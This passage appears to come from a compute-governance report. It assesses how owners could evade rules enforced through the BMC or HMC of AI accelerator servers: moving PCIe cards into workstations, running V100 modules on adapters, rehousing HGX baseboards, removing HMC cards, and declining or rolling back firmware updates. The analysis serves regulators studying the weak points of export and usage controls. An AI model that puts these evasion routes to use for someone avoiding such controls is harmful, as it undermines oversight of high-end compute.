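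Nvidia's own software supports the quotation. Olberding (2025) wrote the start-up program for the GB200's controller in OpenBMC, an open-source project for BMC firmware. The program turns on a power supply while holding the system in reset, then releases the FPGA and its security chip. It enables the main power and releases the system only after receiving signals that the FPGA is ready. A Linux patch from January 2025, which Patchew lists as *[PATCH] ARM*, describes the same controller's wiring, including signals for enabling main power, confirming that it is good, and forcing a shutdown. Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin system also has a BMC, as LKML's *[PATCH v4 2/2] ARM* shows.

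This dependence is stronger than any in the OAM start-up order. If an owner simply removed the BMC from a GB200 board, the board would probably no longer start. But the signals in Olberding's program are ordinary on-off signals, and the program does not present a key or certificate to the board before turning on the power. If the FPGA does not signal that it is ready, the program records an error and continues, which would be strange for a lock. The program also runs whether or not an HMC is present.

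The board therefore needs a controller that performs these tasks, but not necessarily the controller that enforces the rule. Nvidia released the program under an open-source licence, so anyone may read, change and reuse it. *Platform init* (Tanous, 2025), the design note for this part of OpenBMC, describes controlling power supplies as a routine job that many server makers had handled with their own scripts. One of the design's secondary goals is for a single program to start several kinds of server from a DC-SCM, which would make one replacement card useful in more than one model.

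Some MGX boards already accept such cards. Supermicro's *G1SMH*, a motherboard with Nvidia's Grace processor, has an FPGA and supports a DC-SCM, which matches the arrangement in Axiado's quotation. The owner of a board like this might replace the controller and leave the accelerators in place. Whether the replacement works would depend on the board's other security parts and on any checks in the manufacturer's firmware. If the BMC accepts only signed firmware, the owner would need a different card or chip, not just different software.

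Much less is public about HGX systems. Olberding's program starts a board that holds both accelerators and host processors, so it cannot show what an SXM module on a separate baseboard needs. Norton and Ober list the USB link to the HMC but do not say whether the HMC must be running before the modules will start. If it must, a homemade board for SXM modules would have to imitate whatever the HMC does, while an original baseboard would already have an HMC.

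### Whether the host's driver needs a BMC

A module with power and a working PCIe link still needs a driver, the software that lets the host's operating system use it. The available evidence suggests that drivers don't generally require a BMC to report that the server is healthy or approved, though a driver could in principle be written to require this.

The driver uses the data path, not the sideband. The OAM 2.0 specification also requires suppliers to provide host-based tools for the main jobs a BMC might otherwise do, including updating firmware, capping power and checking the quality of the module's links. Without a BMC, a server would lose remote access and need another way to control its fans, but the owner could still maintain the modules.

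On Nvidia's DGX B200, a direct connection between the host and the BMC is optional. Nvidia's instructions explain how an administrator can set up an internal network link between them instead of reaching the BMC over an outside network. The driver probably doesn't depend on that link, because if it did, the accelerators wouldn't work until someone had set it up. Nvidia's drivers also run its PCIe cards in ordinary desktop computers, most of which have no BMC.

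SXM systems could still have a hidden dependence on the BMC or HMC. A host and a BMC can exchange signals without a network, and the HMC might set something on the baseboard that the driver later relies on. Nvidia's public documents do not appear to settle the question. If an SXM module did useful work on a board with neither a BMC nor an HMC, that would show that its generation of hardware doesn't need them, though a later driver or firmware release could still add such a requirement.

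## PCIe cards and single modules in ordinary computers

PCIe cards are very easy to move into ordinary computers because they already fit the slots. Hobbyists have also run one generation of SXM modules, the V100, in desktop computers that have neither a BMC nor an HMC. Nvidia introduced the V100 in 2017, and the modules now sell for as little as $100. For the A100, the H100 and newer modules, public evidence of such use seems to consist mostly of sales listings and secondhand accounts.

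### PCIe cards

A data-center PCIe card needs a standard slot, a power cable and enough airflow. Following Lenovo's *Install a GPU adapter*, a technician presses the card into its slot, plugs in the power cable and fastens one or two screws, then five more on a bar across the chassis. To remove the card, the technician reverses these steps. Many workstations have no BMC, so an owner can avoid rules enforced through the BMC by moving the card to one of them.

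Manufacturers still sell powerful accelerators as PCIe cards. A datasheet from Supermicro (2026) lists Nvidia's H200 NVL, two versions of the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell and the older H100 cards for a server that holds up to eight double-width cards.

| Card | Memory | Highest power | Fast link to other cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 PCIe | 80 GB | 350 W | NVLink bridge, two cards |
| H100 NVL | 94 GB | 400 W | NVLink bridge, two cards |
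| H200 NVL | 141 GB | 600 W | NVLink bridge, two or four cards |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | 96 GB | 600 W | None |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Max-Q Workstation Edition | 96 GB | 300 W | None |

The H200 NVL has as much memory as the H200 module. Its NVLink bridge is a small connector that sits across the tops of neighbouring cards, and the owner can move it with them. Four of these cards therefore keep their fast links in any computer with enough power, cooling and suitably spaced slots. An owner could also move a Max-Q card from a governed server into a workstation, the kind of computer Nvidia makes it for.

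Some cards may never enter a governed server. A buyer who gets a loose card from a dealer doesn't need to remove it from a server. In Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU*, the H100 cards have their own part numbers, while the SXM5 boards are available only in servers that Lenovo builds to order. Nvidia first presented the 94 GB H100 NVL as a pair of cards with 188 GB in total, according to ServeTheHome's *Can You Run the 94GB NVIDIA H100 NVL PCIe*, but Lenovo lists it as a single card.

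Cooling is the main practical difference between a server and a workstation. Most data-center cards have no fans and depend on the chassis to blow air through them. The H100 card in Nvidia's product brief (2023) fills two slots and gives off up to 350 watts of heat. Lenovo requires stronger fans in its server for any card above 400 watts. Such a card would overheat and slow down in a workstation with ordinary fans, so the owner has to add louder ones. Eight 600-watt cards would also draw 4.8 kW before counting the host, far more than an ordinary workstation's power supply can deliver. One or two cards are much easier to accommodate.

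An ordinary motherboard may also fail to recognise the card. In *A100 PCIe isn't recognized by BIOS*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user describes an 80 GB A100 card that a consumer motherboard did not detect, although the card grew hot and so had power. A gaming card worked in the same machine. ScottE, replying to another user on the forum, wrote that the A100 is meant for servers, not consumer desktops. One common cause is that the start-up firmware on consumer boards often sets aside too few addresses for the card's memory. The user had already turned on the usual setting for this. An owner can get around the problem by choosing a different motherboard, which costs little compared with the accelerator.

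Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what share of the world's deployed AI computing power is in PCIe cards. Large training clusters mostly use modules, so the share is probably less than half. A regulator would want the figure before relying on a BMC rule, because the rule would do almost nothing to keep these cards in managed servers.

### The V100 on adapter boards

An adapter board holds one SXM module and plugs into a PCIe slot. It provides the few baseboard functions that a single module needs, including the start-up signals, and usually leaves out NVLink. Several people have shown that this works for the V100.

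Tom's Hardware's *$200 'socketed' Nvidia AI GPU for servers hacked into a PCIe card* describes the best-measured case. The YouTuber Hardware Haven bought a 16 GB V100 module for $100 and an adapter for about the same, and ran them in an ordinary desktop with a home-made cooling duct. The module produced 130 tokens (words or parts of words) a second running a language model with 20 billion parameters, while a newer AMD gaming card with the same amount of memory produced about 90. On a smaller model, the V100 produced 108 tokens a second, compared with 76 for an Nvidia RTX 3060.

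Hardware Haven also lowered the module's power limit from 300 to 100 watts, which slowed the smaller model by 12%, from 108 to 95 tokens a second. For this kind of work, a governed server's BMC could cut an accelerator's power limit by two-thirds and hardly slow it, so power caps are a weak tool even against an owner who leaves the accelerators in governed servers.

*I Put a Datacenter GPU in My Gaming PC for £200* (Molnar, 2026) describes a similar build with another 16 GB module. Molnar split a 27-billion-parameter model between the V100 and a gaming card already in the computer, and got 32 tokens a second. The worst drawback was the adapter's fan noise of 82 decibels, which *Industrial GPU Adapted For The Desktop* (Cockfield, 2026) compares to a lawnmower. Molnar eventually slowed the fan, and the module still stayed below 50°C under load, according to *Hacking a Server-Grade NVIDIA GPU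 Into a Home Desktop* (Bild).

The host computer can be very modest. *Solebox* describes a V100 module, bought for around $300, on an adapter in a small 16-core computer that drew 11 watts without it. The computer recognised the module, which is weaker evidence than a completed job would be. *Homelabber's $3,500 build straps four 32GB Nvidia V100s* (Downing, 2026) reports on a Lenovo mini PC with four V100s attached, giving it 128 GB of accelerator memory. The original firmware could accommodate only two of them, so the builder replaced it. The finished system generated 285 tokens a second with a 27-billion-parameter model.

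V100 modules are now sold with the adapter already fitted, so buyers don't need to assemble them. A commenter on Hackaday's *Getting A Proprietary-Bus GPU Onto PCIe Enables Cheaper Local LLMs, For Now* (2026) has seen many on eBay. Another notes that the PCIe version of the V100 has also become cheap, with one offered for $350, so adapters may be losing their price advantage.

Age limits these modules more than the missing baseboard does. Nvidia's newer drivers no longer support the V100, and Molnar had to use older versions of several pieces of software to keep both accelerators working. The V100 is also slow by current standards, with a peak of about 125 trillion operations a second for 16-bit AI arithmetic, against 989 trillion for an H100 module. Matching one eight-module H100 baseboard would take about 63 V100s, even if they could work together perfectly. A regulator worried about frontier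 models would have little reason to care about this trade, but it matters as evidence that a proprietary socket and unpublished specifications did not stop third parties from making a cheap adapter once enough modules reached the second-hand market.

### The A100, the H100 and later modules

Nvidia has changed the SXM format with almost every new design, so adapters for one generation generally do not fit the next, and adapter makers have to design new ones. The V100 modules in these builds use SXM2, the A100 uses SXM4 and the H100 uses SXM5.

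Sellers have offered A100 modules with adapter boards attached, but a listing does not show that the combination can run a long job at full power. A poster in the Tom's Hardware forum thread *Who needs a supercomputer when you've got an NVIDIA A100* dismisses SXM4 modules as unworkable without the right server board, but reports no test, so the post is weak evidence.

The only evidence for the H100 case is a 2024 advertisement on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for used goods, for an SXM5 adapter priced at 114 yuan, or about $16. Connatser reports in *You can install Nvidia's fastest AI GPU into a PCIe slot* that the seller did not yet know whether the adapter was any good. In *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA's Top H100 AI GPUs*, Zuhair calculated from the board's connectors that it could deliver about 525 watts, while an H100 module can draw 700 watts. Even if the board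 worked, its owner would have to limit the module to three-quarters of its rated power, and the board's PCIe 4.0 link would be half as fast as the one the H100 supports.

No one appears to have documented an H100 module working on such an adapter as of December 2026. Anonymous forum commenters mention a hobbyist who had succeeded with V100s, spent some time trying the same with an H100, and failed. They do not explain why, and one person's failure is weak evidence of what a company with electrical engineers and test equipment could do.

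The H100 could have a technical barrier that the V100 lacks. Nvidia's software normally sets up the NVLink switches on an HGX board before the accelerators can run jobs. In *Successful Dual NVIDIA H200 NVL Passthrough + Full NVLink (NV18)*, a thread for users of the Proxmox server software, one user tried to give a virtual machine a few of the modules on an H200 baseboard. They worked only when the virtual machine had all eight modules and the four switches. A lone module on an adapter would have no switches. But cloud companies rent out single H100s from eight-module servers, so the modules can evidently work alone when the software allows it. The Proxmox user may have had the wrong settings.

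Money may explain the gap just as well. A hobbyist who ruins a V100 loses $100, but ruining a working H100 would lose them many thousands. Anyone who wants one H100 in a workstation can also buy the PCIe card. Owners of working H100 modules have mostly kept them in their original servers, which are still valuable as complete machines. If those servers reach the scrap trade in large numbers, adapter makers will have the same incentive they had with the V100. A rule that pushed owners to strip servers earlier would create that incentive sooner.

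Power draw alone makes Nvidia's Blackwell modules even harder to use in ordinary computers. A B200 module can draw 1,000 watts, more than three times as much as a V100, and there seems to be no public test of one on a single-module adapter.

### OAM modules

OAM modules should be easier to use in ordinary computers than Nvidia's modules, because the Open Compute Project publishes their connectors, voltages and start-up order, while Nvidia shares those details only with its partners. Their main link to the host is also ordinary PCIe. According to Supermicro's documentation, the link on Intel's Gaudi 3 module starts at sixteen lanes and, if that fails, drops to eight, four, two or one. A connection with fewer lanes would therefore slow this module but not necessarily stop it from running.

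Power is a larger difficulty. AMD rates its MI350X at 1,000 watts and lists its power source as a 54-volt Universal Baseboard. A desktop power supply provides 12 volts at most, so an adapter would have to convert the voltage or use a separate supply. The MI350X's seven links to neighbouring modules, at 153 GB/s each, would be unused.

AMD describes its older MI250 as two GPU chips in one module, each with 64 GB of memory. An adapter that connected only one chip to the host might leave half of the module unusable.

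Second-hand MI250s are in circulation. In *Hpe AMD Mi250 Gpu Testing*, a thread on the support forum of the server maker HPE, someone whose job is to test loose HPE-branded modules asks for the minimum equipment needed, ideally a budget server. Hobbyists elsewhere complain that modules from HPE machines need something else from HPE's hardware that nobody has identified. If they are right, HPE has added a dependency that the open specification does not require. There appears to be no public demonstration of an MI250 or a later AMD module on a single-module adapter.

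Demand seems to have mattered more than documentation in getting adapters made. Adapter makers produced a $100 board for Nvidia's closed SXM2 format, which had a glut of cheap modules, but no similar product for the open OAM format has a public record of working. An owner with thousands of OAM modules could by itself create enough demand for one.

### What training loses without NVLink

An accelerator on an adapter, or a card without an NVLink bridge, can exchange data with other accelerators only through PCIe or a network. Nvidia lists the H100 module's bandwidth as 900 GB/s over NVLink and 128 GB/s over PCIe 5.0, with half of each figure available in each direction.

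The difference shows up in training. In the simplest arrangement, eight accelerators hold copies of the same model, and each calculates a gradient from different examples. A gradient is a list of small corrections, with one number for every parameter. The accelerators have to average their gradients before the next step, or their copies will no longer match. For a model with 70 billion parameters and two bytes per number, each gradient is 140 GB.

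A standard way to average them is to arrange the accelerators in a ring and cut each gradient into eight pieces of 17.5 GB. In seven rounds, each accelerator passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers. Every piece then has a complete total somewhere in the ring, and seven more rounds carry the totals to everyone. With n accelerators and a gradient of size S, each accelerator sends

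2 × (n − 1)/n × S = 2 × 7/8 × 140 GB = 245 GB

and receives the same amount. At full speed this takes 245/450 ≈ 0.5 seconds over NVLink and 245/64 ≈ 3.8 seconds over PCIe 5.0. The PCIe 4.0 adapter from the 2024 listing would need 7.7 seconds. If the accelerators were in eight separate computers with 10-gigabit network connections, which carry at most 1.25 GB/s, the exchange would take more than three minutes.

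The slowdown depends on how long the accelerators calculate between exchanges. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or 420 billion for this model. If each H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, eight of them would process 32,768 tokens in about 4.3 seconds. If the exchange began only after that calculation finished, the whole step would take 4.8 seconds with NVLink and 8.1 seconds with PCIe, which is 68% longer. With about a million tokens between exchanges, the calculation would take 138 seconds, and the step would be only 2% longer with PCIe than with NVLink.

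The second case applies only if every accelerator can hold the entire model. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 TB for this model, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. The accelerators therefore have to divide the model and fetch the missing parts from one another as they work. One common method raises the traffic by about half and repeats most of it for each batch small enough to fit in memory, so waiting longer between updates saves much less. Software can overlap some of the traffic with calculation, but an ordinary desktop makes the problem worse because its processor usually has enough PCIe lanes for only one accelerator at full width.

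Measurements with A100s show the same pattern. Smith (2020), in *NVIDIA Announces PCIe A100 Accelerator*, reports that the 250-watt card runs at about 90% of the module's speed on work for a single accelerator. The difference can be far larger when four accelerators work together. In *Discrepancy between A100 PCIe and A100 SMX4*, a user of Nvidia's developer forum reports that four cards reached about 110 trillion operations a second, only 23% of the 485 trillion from four modules, on a benchmark that solves large systems of equations with low-precision arithmetic. The user suspected that NVLink explained the gap, but a reply warned that such results depend heavily on how each server connects its parts, so the missing links may not account for all of it.

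### Work that survives separation

A model that fits on one accelerator loses very little performance in an ordinary computer if it only answers queries. The host sends the model's parameters over PCIe once, which ideally takes about a second for 64 GB. After that, the traffic is mostly text. A thousand tokens a second, at four bytes each, use 4 KB/s of a link that can carry 64 GB/s.

The accelerator's own memory bandwidth usually limits the speed instead. The accelerator has to read the model's parameters from its memory to produce each new token. Bild gives the V100's memory bandwidth as 900 GB/s, so a model that occupies 9 GB and uses all its parameters for every token could produce at most about 100 tokens a second in a single conversation. That limit is the same on an adapter as on the original baseboard. An owner with a thousand accelerators could run a separate copy of the model on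 each one, serving different users, without a fast link between them.

A model too large for one accelerator can still run over slow links if the owner divides it by layers. Each accelerator runs one group of layers and passes its result to the next. In a typical 70-billion-parameter model, that result is 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes. Over a link of only 1 GB/s, each transfer would take about 16 microseconds, so the seven transfers among eight accelerators would take about a tenth of a millisecond in total.

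A benchmark in the Nvidia forum thread *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)* is close to this case. In July 2026, eight cards built around the same chip as the A100 generated about 30 tokens a second despite links of about 1 GB/s. Each token therefore took about 33 milliseconds, so the transfers in the 70-billion-parameter example would take well under 1% of that time.

A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article had worse results with several V100-based cards on restricted PCIe links. One card was very fast, two together were acceptable and three were extremely slow. The way the software divides the model probably explains some of the difference. Many systems split every layer across all the accelerators to answer each query sooner, but the accelerators then have to exchange results many times per token. This slows long prompts the most, because the accelerators process thousands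 of tokens at once and have to exchange results for all of them.

The table gives rough figures for a 70-billion-parameter model, except in the first row, where the model must be small enough for one accelerator.

| Work | Data each accelerator sends | Loss without NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| Answering queries, whole model on one accelerator | None to other accelerators | Almost none |
| Answering queries, model divided by layers | 16 KB per token | Small |
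| Answering queries, every layer divided eight ways | About 4.6 MB per token, in 160 exchanges | Moderate for short prompts, large for long ones |
| Fine-tuning 100 million added parameters, with a full copy of the model on each of eight accelerators | 0.35 GB per step | Small |
| Training all parameters on eight accelerators | At least 245 GB per step | Large unless steps are very long |

The fine-tuning row describes a popular shortcut in which the developer leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters. Exchanging the gradients for these parameters takes about 5 milliseconds over PCIe 5.0. This method requires accelerators with enough memory for the whole model, perhaps in compressed form.

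Losing NVLink would therefore discourage an owner who wants to train a large model from scratch far more than one who wants to run a finished model for many users. Some training would also be less affected. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, and producing those attempts is the same kind of work as answering queries. An owner could produce the attempts on separated accelerators and keep a smaller group on intact baseboards to update the model.

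## Moving a whole baseboard into another chassis

Moving a whole baseboard is easier than moving its modules one at a time, because the parts that are hardest to copy stay on the board. On an HGX board, these are the module sockets, start-up logic and NVLink switches. The new chassis only has to match the connectors along the board's edge. Nvidia has published much of the information needed to design for those connectors, and many manufacturers already build chassis around them.

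Any rules in the server's BMC stay with the old chassis, but the HMC and any rules in its firmware move with the baseboard.

### The 2022 specification

Nvidia gave the Open Compute Project a specification, dated May 2022, for its Hopper board, which holds H100 modules. Nvidia wanted other accelerator makers to reuse HGX servers, but the document also helps anyone who has a board and needs a chassis. According to the Open Compute Project, the contribution included drawings and a map of the connector pins.

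Norton and Ober allow 6,860 watts for the board. Eight modules at 700 watts each account for 5,600 watts, which leaves 1,260 watts for the switches and everything else. The board tolerates any supply voltage from 40 to 59.5 volts. It fits a standard 19-inch rack or the Open Compute Project's rack design, and 17 screws hold it in its tray.

Besides the eight PCIe 5.0 links to the modules, the board has a two-lane PCIe 4.0 link to the NVLink system, which includes four switch chips. The board's clock and reset signals are arranged by default as they are on the A100 board, so a manufacturer could reuse part of an older chassis design.

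The document covers management in much less detail. Its hardware management section only names the types of connection and refers readers to the pin map. For advice on the PCIe layout, a designer needs Nvidia's partner-only design guide or an existing server to examine. In 2022, Norton and Ober already put the number of HGX systems in production at hundreds of thousands.

### What changed on later boards

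The newer boards need more power, and the B300 board also includes the network chips, so an owner can't assume that an H100 chassis will run one.

| Board | Power | Network chips | HMC in Lenovo's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Up to 6.86 kW for the H100 board | On cards in the chassis | Separate card, two screws |
| B200 | 8 kW for the modules alone | On cards in the chassis | Separate card, two screws |
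| B300 | About 14.5 kW for a complete DGX server | On the baseboard | Separate card, one screw |

Eight B200 modules at 1,000 watts each would exceed the H100 board's power limit even without the switches. A chassis designed only for that limit would need stronger power supplies and better cooling, or the owner would have to cap each module's power.

The network chips on the B300 board are a bigger change. GIGABYTE's product page for the *G4L4-SD3-LAX7*, a B300 server, lists eight network ports of 800 gigabits a second, connected to Nvidia ConnectX-8 chips on the board. Each port can carry 100 gigabytes a second in each direction, more than the 63 gigabytes of a sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 link. The new chassis must have matching ports and cables, which older chassis lack. But an owner who moves several B300 boards already has most of the network hardware needed to link them into a cluster.

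The network chips on a B300 board move with the accelerators, whereas the owner of an H100 server could leave the network cards behind. A rule in the network chips' firmware would therefore be harder to avoid on a B300 board, which strengthens Petrie and Aarne's case for putting rules in the network card.

Nvidia has announced an eight-accelerator board for its next generation, Rubin, but little about it is public, so it is unclear whether the board will fit a B300 chassis. Nvidia's *Supported Baseboards*, a list for one of its diagnostic tools, includes eight-accelerator boards for Hopper, B200 and B300 but not for Rubin.

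### How the HMC and the BMC divide the work

The draft management standard by Blocker and colleagues, together with Norton and Ober's specification and guidance from DMTF, gives this picture of how a board with its own controller, such as the HMC, works with its server:

1. The chassis supplies power, clocks and reset signals. A programmable logic chip on the baseboard detects which arrangement of clocks and resets the chassis uses. If the chassis does not specify one, the board uses its default.
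2. The HMC takes stock of the accelerators, switches and sensors on the board.
3. The server's BMC connects to the HMC and copies its inventory. DMTF's *Redfish Aggregation Guidance for Compute Expansion Modules* (2025) describes how the BMC merges the two lists, so that an administrator sees one server instead of a server and a separate board.
4. While the board is running, the HMC reports on its condition. The most urgent readings, such as temperatures, go to the BMC over a direct low-speed connection so that the BMC can adjust the fans in time.
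5. When an administrator wants to update firmware or check the accelerators' identity, the BMC sends the request to the HMC, which carries it out on the board.

The BMC therefore makes most of the decisions about the server as a whole, and the HMC looks after the board.

| Task | HMC | Server's BMC |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Collects temperatures | Runs the fans |
| Firmware updates | Installs them on the board's chips | Receives the file from the administrator |
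| Attestation | Passes on requests and signed answers | Decides when to check and what to do about a failure |
| Power budget | Reports the board's power use | Divides the server's power among its parts |
| Main power | No public role | Turns the server on and off |

On the DGX B300, the BMC holds the policies that divide the server's power. An example from Nvidia gives 70% to the accelerators and 15% each to the processors and memory. If someone moved the baseboard, these policies would stay in the old chassis, and the new chassis would apply its own.

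The BMC does not fully control the HMC. Nvidia blocks remote commands to restart or shut down the HMC, citing security. But the HMC still takes most of its instructions from the controller above it. *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases* (Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu) describes the board's controller as managed directly by the enclosure's controller. In a new chassis, that would be the new owner's BMC.

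The new BMC might be unable to log in to the HMC if the old one had set a password. DMTF suggests that the BMC might use the HMC's account settings to manage its own login and other access rights. Technicians would have the same problem after replacing a failed motherboard, so manufacturers presumably have a way to reset the password. None of these public documents requires the HMC to check that it is still in its original server.

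### Whether a board starts if no BMC answers

No public document appears to settle this, though Nvidia's partner-only documents probably do.

Some evidence suggests that a board that is already running can tolerate losing contact with the BMC. Nvidia's firmware notes for the DGX H100 and H200 describe a rare fault, since fixed, in which the BMC might not detect the HMC after the BMC restarted. Nvidia describes this as a visibility problem and does not mention the accelerators stopping. This is only weak evidence that a board could start from cold without the BMC, because the BMC had presumably helped to start the server.

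According to *PowerEdge*, a Dell support article about the H100 board, Dell's management controller does not list the baseboard's firmware while the server is off. It would therefore be hard for the controller to check that firmware before turning on the power. The controller could still identify the board by other means, for example from the small memory chip that holds its serial number.

The HMC may not be essential to every design either. AMI, which writes BMC firmware for server makers, sells an add-on for managing Nvidia accelerators, and its *NVIDIA GPGPU Accelerator Pack* (2024) lists support for platforms with and without an HMC. But a board that Nvidia designed around an HMC might still need one.

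Whether an HGX board can start without a BMC matters most to someone building a chassis from scratch. Commercial chassis for these boards come with a BMC that already works with them, so a buyer only needs a chassis whose BMC does not apply the rule.

### Putting the rule in the HMC instead

A regulator could ask Nvidia to put the rule in the HMC's firmware. That one change would cover HGX boards in every manufacturer's chassis, so moving a board would no longer be enough to escape the rule.

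The main weakness is that the HMC is on a small removable card. Lenovo's *Remove the HMC card* describes unfastening two screws to take it off the H100 or H200 board, and the B300 board uses only one. The accelerator tray has to come out of the server first, but someone moving the whole board has to do that anyway. Dell (2024) has a training video on replacing the same card in its H100 server, so spare cards must exist for repairs. Any made before the rule took effect would not implement it.

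Firmware updates are another weakness. The HMCs already in use have no such rule, so Nvidia would have to add it with an update. On DGX servers, the update reaches the board through the server's BMC, which the owner controls, and the owner could choose not to install it. An owner who had installed it might try to go back to an older version. The DGX B300 normally accepts only newer firmware, but Nvidia documents an administrator setting that overrides this. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to make the HMC itself reject older versions.

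Nvidia could make the rule much stronger by designing the accelerators to run only with an HMC that proves its identity and has current firmware, but there is no public sign that its modules work this way.

### What the new chassis must supply

An owner can avoid most of the design work by using a chassis made for the same generation of board. An owner who adapts a different chassis has to provide several things.

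The baseboard needs a host computer. Its eight modules use sixteen PCIe lanes each, or 128 in total, far more than a desktop processor has. Server makers often use PCIe switch chips, which let several devices share one connection to a processor. The DGX B300 has two in its motherboard tray. Lower bandwidth to the host would slow data loading but not the NVLink connections between the accelerators.

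**Power.** The GIGABYTE server has ten power supplies, each supplying about 3 kW at 54 volts. Five can run the server and the other five are spares, so about 15 kW is available even if half of them fail. In Nvidia's example readings, an idle B300 board draws 736 watts, of which 222 watts goes to parts other than the accelerators.

The new chassis has to support the board's cooling system. GIGABYTE's liquid-cooled B300 server needs coolant no warmer than 45°C and includes leak detection. Lenovo's liquid-cooled B200 server has separate cold plates for the front accelerators, the rear accelerators and the switches. To move such a board into an air-cooled chassis, the owner would have to replace all the cold plates with heat sinks and might need to replace the thermal material between them and the chips.

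The new BMC also has to read the board's temperatures, because it runs the fans. If it can't, the owner could run the fans at full speed all the time, which would make more noise and use more electricity.

**Switch software.** Fabric Manager runs on the host and sets up the NVLink switches by recording in each one which connections lead to which accelerators. On B200 and B300 boards, it works with a second program, the NVLink Subnet Manager. Nvidia distributes both for download alongside its drivers, so an owner can install them on the new server as on the old one.

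A baseboard still needs Fabric Manager after it is moved, so Nvidia could also change that program to require a permit before setting up the switches. But the program runs on a host that the owner controls, and an owner could keep using an older version with an older driver. The rule would affect future accelerators more, because they would need new versions of the software from the start.

Once the switches are working, the moved board has the same fast links as before. Separating the modules would slow training, so moving the whole board is the better choice for anyone who wants to train large models.

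### Who sells suitable chassis

Many companies make chassis for HGX boards. Norton and Ober write that most of the world's server brands and contract manufacturers build HGX systems. Supermicro, Lenovo, Dell and GIGABYTE sell them, and Cisco (2026) has published a set-up guide for its C880A M8, another server for the B300 board.

Chinese companies also have experience with these designs. A manual on ManualsHive from Inspur, a Chinese manufacturer, describes a server for eight A100 modules. An owner in China may therefore not need a foreign company to design a chassis, although newer boards need more power and cooling than the A100 board.

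An empty chassis may be harder to buy than a complete server. GIGABYTE sells its B300 server as a "barebone", which usually means without processors, memory or drives, but the version it lists includes the Nvidia board. It gives separate part numbers for the motherboard and some of the smaller boards, but not for the chassis without the Nvidia board. An owner who has only an Nvidia board could look for a second-hand server whose Nvidia board has failed, buy spare parts, or order a chassis from a contract manufacturer.

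DMTF writes that such boards are often available on the open market for server makers to build into their products. A company that buys a new board this way can put it directly into an unmanaged server, just as the buyer of a loose PCIe card can. A rule that applies to BMCs in finished servers would miss these boards unless it also covered board sales.

The firmware business is more concentrated than the hardware business. AMI sells BMC firmware to many server makers, and its add-on supports the HGX B300 and several other Nvidia platforms. The DGX B300's BMC also returns data containing AMI's name, which suggests that Nvidia uses AMI's software in its own servers. A regulator could reach several brands at once by having AMI include a rule in its standard firmware. A whitebox maker could avoid AMI's firmware by using OpenBMC, but it would have to do more of the work to support the board.

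### The labor involved

Manufacturers design the baseboard so that technicians can replace it, and their service manuals show that the work requires care but is routine. Lenovo's *Install the GPU baseboard* calls for two people and a lift that can support 181 kg to install a B300 board. They need torque-limiting screwdrivers and several special tools, including one for the network cables. After fastening 17 screws, they reinstall the eight accelerators and reconnect the cables.

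A liquid-cooled board takes longer to move. For the B200, Lenovo's *Install the B200 GPU baseboard* requires reusable service kits, which Lenovo recommends keeping on site. Technicians tighten the screws on each accelerator in three stages. To keep the module level, two people, or one person using both hands, turn opposite screws at the same time. Technicians must then reinstall the cold plates, the power unit, the processors and the fans.

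Technicians can sometimes remove a baseboard with its accelerators still attached. Dell instructs technicians replacing an A100 baseboard to leave all the accelerators in place and release 16 screws that hold the board to its tray. Leaving them in place saves time and reduces the risk of damaging a socket, so an owner moving a working board would probably do the same where the design allows it.

Dell also documents a procedure very close to moving a baseboard into another chassis. In Dell's *How to Replace the Chassis on a PowerEdge XE9680L*, a technician slides out the accelerator tray, removes the other parts until only the empty chassis is left, and then begins installation. After this repair, the server is normally the same type and has its original management controller. An owner evading a rule would use a different controller, but the lifting, unscrewing and reconnecting would be much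 the same.

None of these manuals gives a total time. If moving one board takes two technicians a full eight-hour day, including tests, moving 1,000 boards would take 16,000 hours of labor, or about nine technicians working for a year. This is two hours for each of the 8,000 accelerators. Even if the real figure were several times higher, labor alone would not deter a large company or a state.

Wear is not much of an obstacle either. Norton and Ober rate the Hopper board's power and PCIe connectors for 200 cycles of insertion and removal, so an owner could move the board back for an inspection and out again many times.

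### Open baseboards for OAM modules

A Universal Baseboard (UBB) gives an owner more freedom than an HGX board because open specifications cover its connections to both the chassis and the OAM modules. For HGX, only the chassis connection has a public specification. Owners of either board can look for another chassis, but an owner of OAM modules could also commission a new baseboard, with or without a management controller.

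AMD's eight-accelerator boards are the most prominent UBB products. Like Nvidia's, they have their own management processor on a removable card. ServeTheHome's *This is the AMD SMC for its Instinct UBB* reports that a technician can undo a few screws and slide the card out. The card apparently uses the AST2600, a chip that many servers use for their main BMC. A rule in AMD's management card would therefore have the same weakness as one in Nvidia's HMC.

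The open UBB specifications do not include AMD's firmware for the MI300X. According to AMD's release notes, that firmware package covers the management card, two programmable logic chips, the chips that refresh the PCIe signals and a security chip. Someone who designed a new baseboard instead of moving AMD's original would have to write replacements for some of this firmware, or find out whether AMD's modules could run without it.

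The connections between AMD's modules are simpler. Each of the eight modules links directly to the other seven, for a total of 28 links. There are no switches to set up, so the new host does not need an equivalent of Fabric Manager. Meta included this layout among its examples when it introduced the OAM format.

The similarity between UBB and HGX could also make more chassis available. Norton and Ober expected UBB 2.0 to include everything in the HGX specification and add to it. In principle, a chassis built for an AMD board might accept an H100 board, since the dimensions, power and host connections should be similar. The BMC would still need software for the H100 board. Supermicro's *Redfish 5.0* (2025), a guide to its management software, has separate functions for updating the control logic and signal chips on a UBB. There appears to be no public example of anyone moving an Nvidia board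 into a chassis built for AMD.

Standardized baseboards may become less important. Open Compute Project's *OCP-SVR-OAI-Open_Accelerator_Infrastructure* (2023), the project page for UBB and OAM, includes an August 2024 message about a noticeable fall in the group's activity. According to the message, the fall is partly due to designs that connect accelerators across a whole rack and that manufacturers may customize for a single buyer, and more powerful PCIe cards are likely to replace modules that use less than a kilowatt. If that continues, more owners will have either cards that fit ordinary servers or systems that work only in a particular rack, and fewer will have a board they can move between chassis from different makers.

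## Rack-scale systems that cannot be taken apart by module

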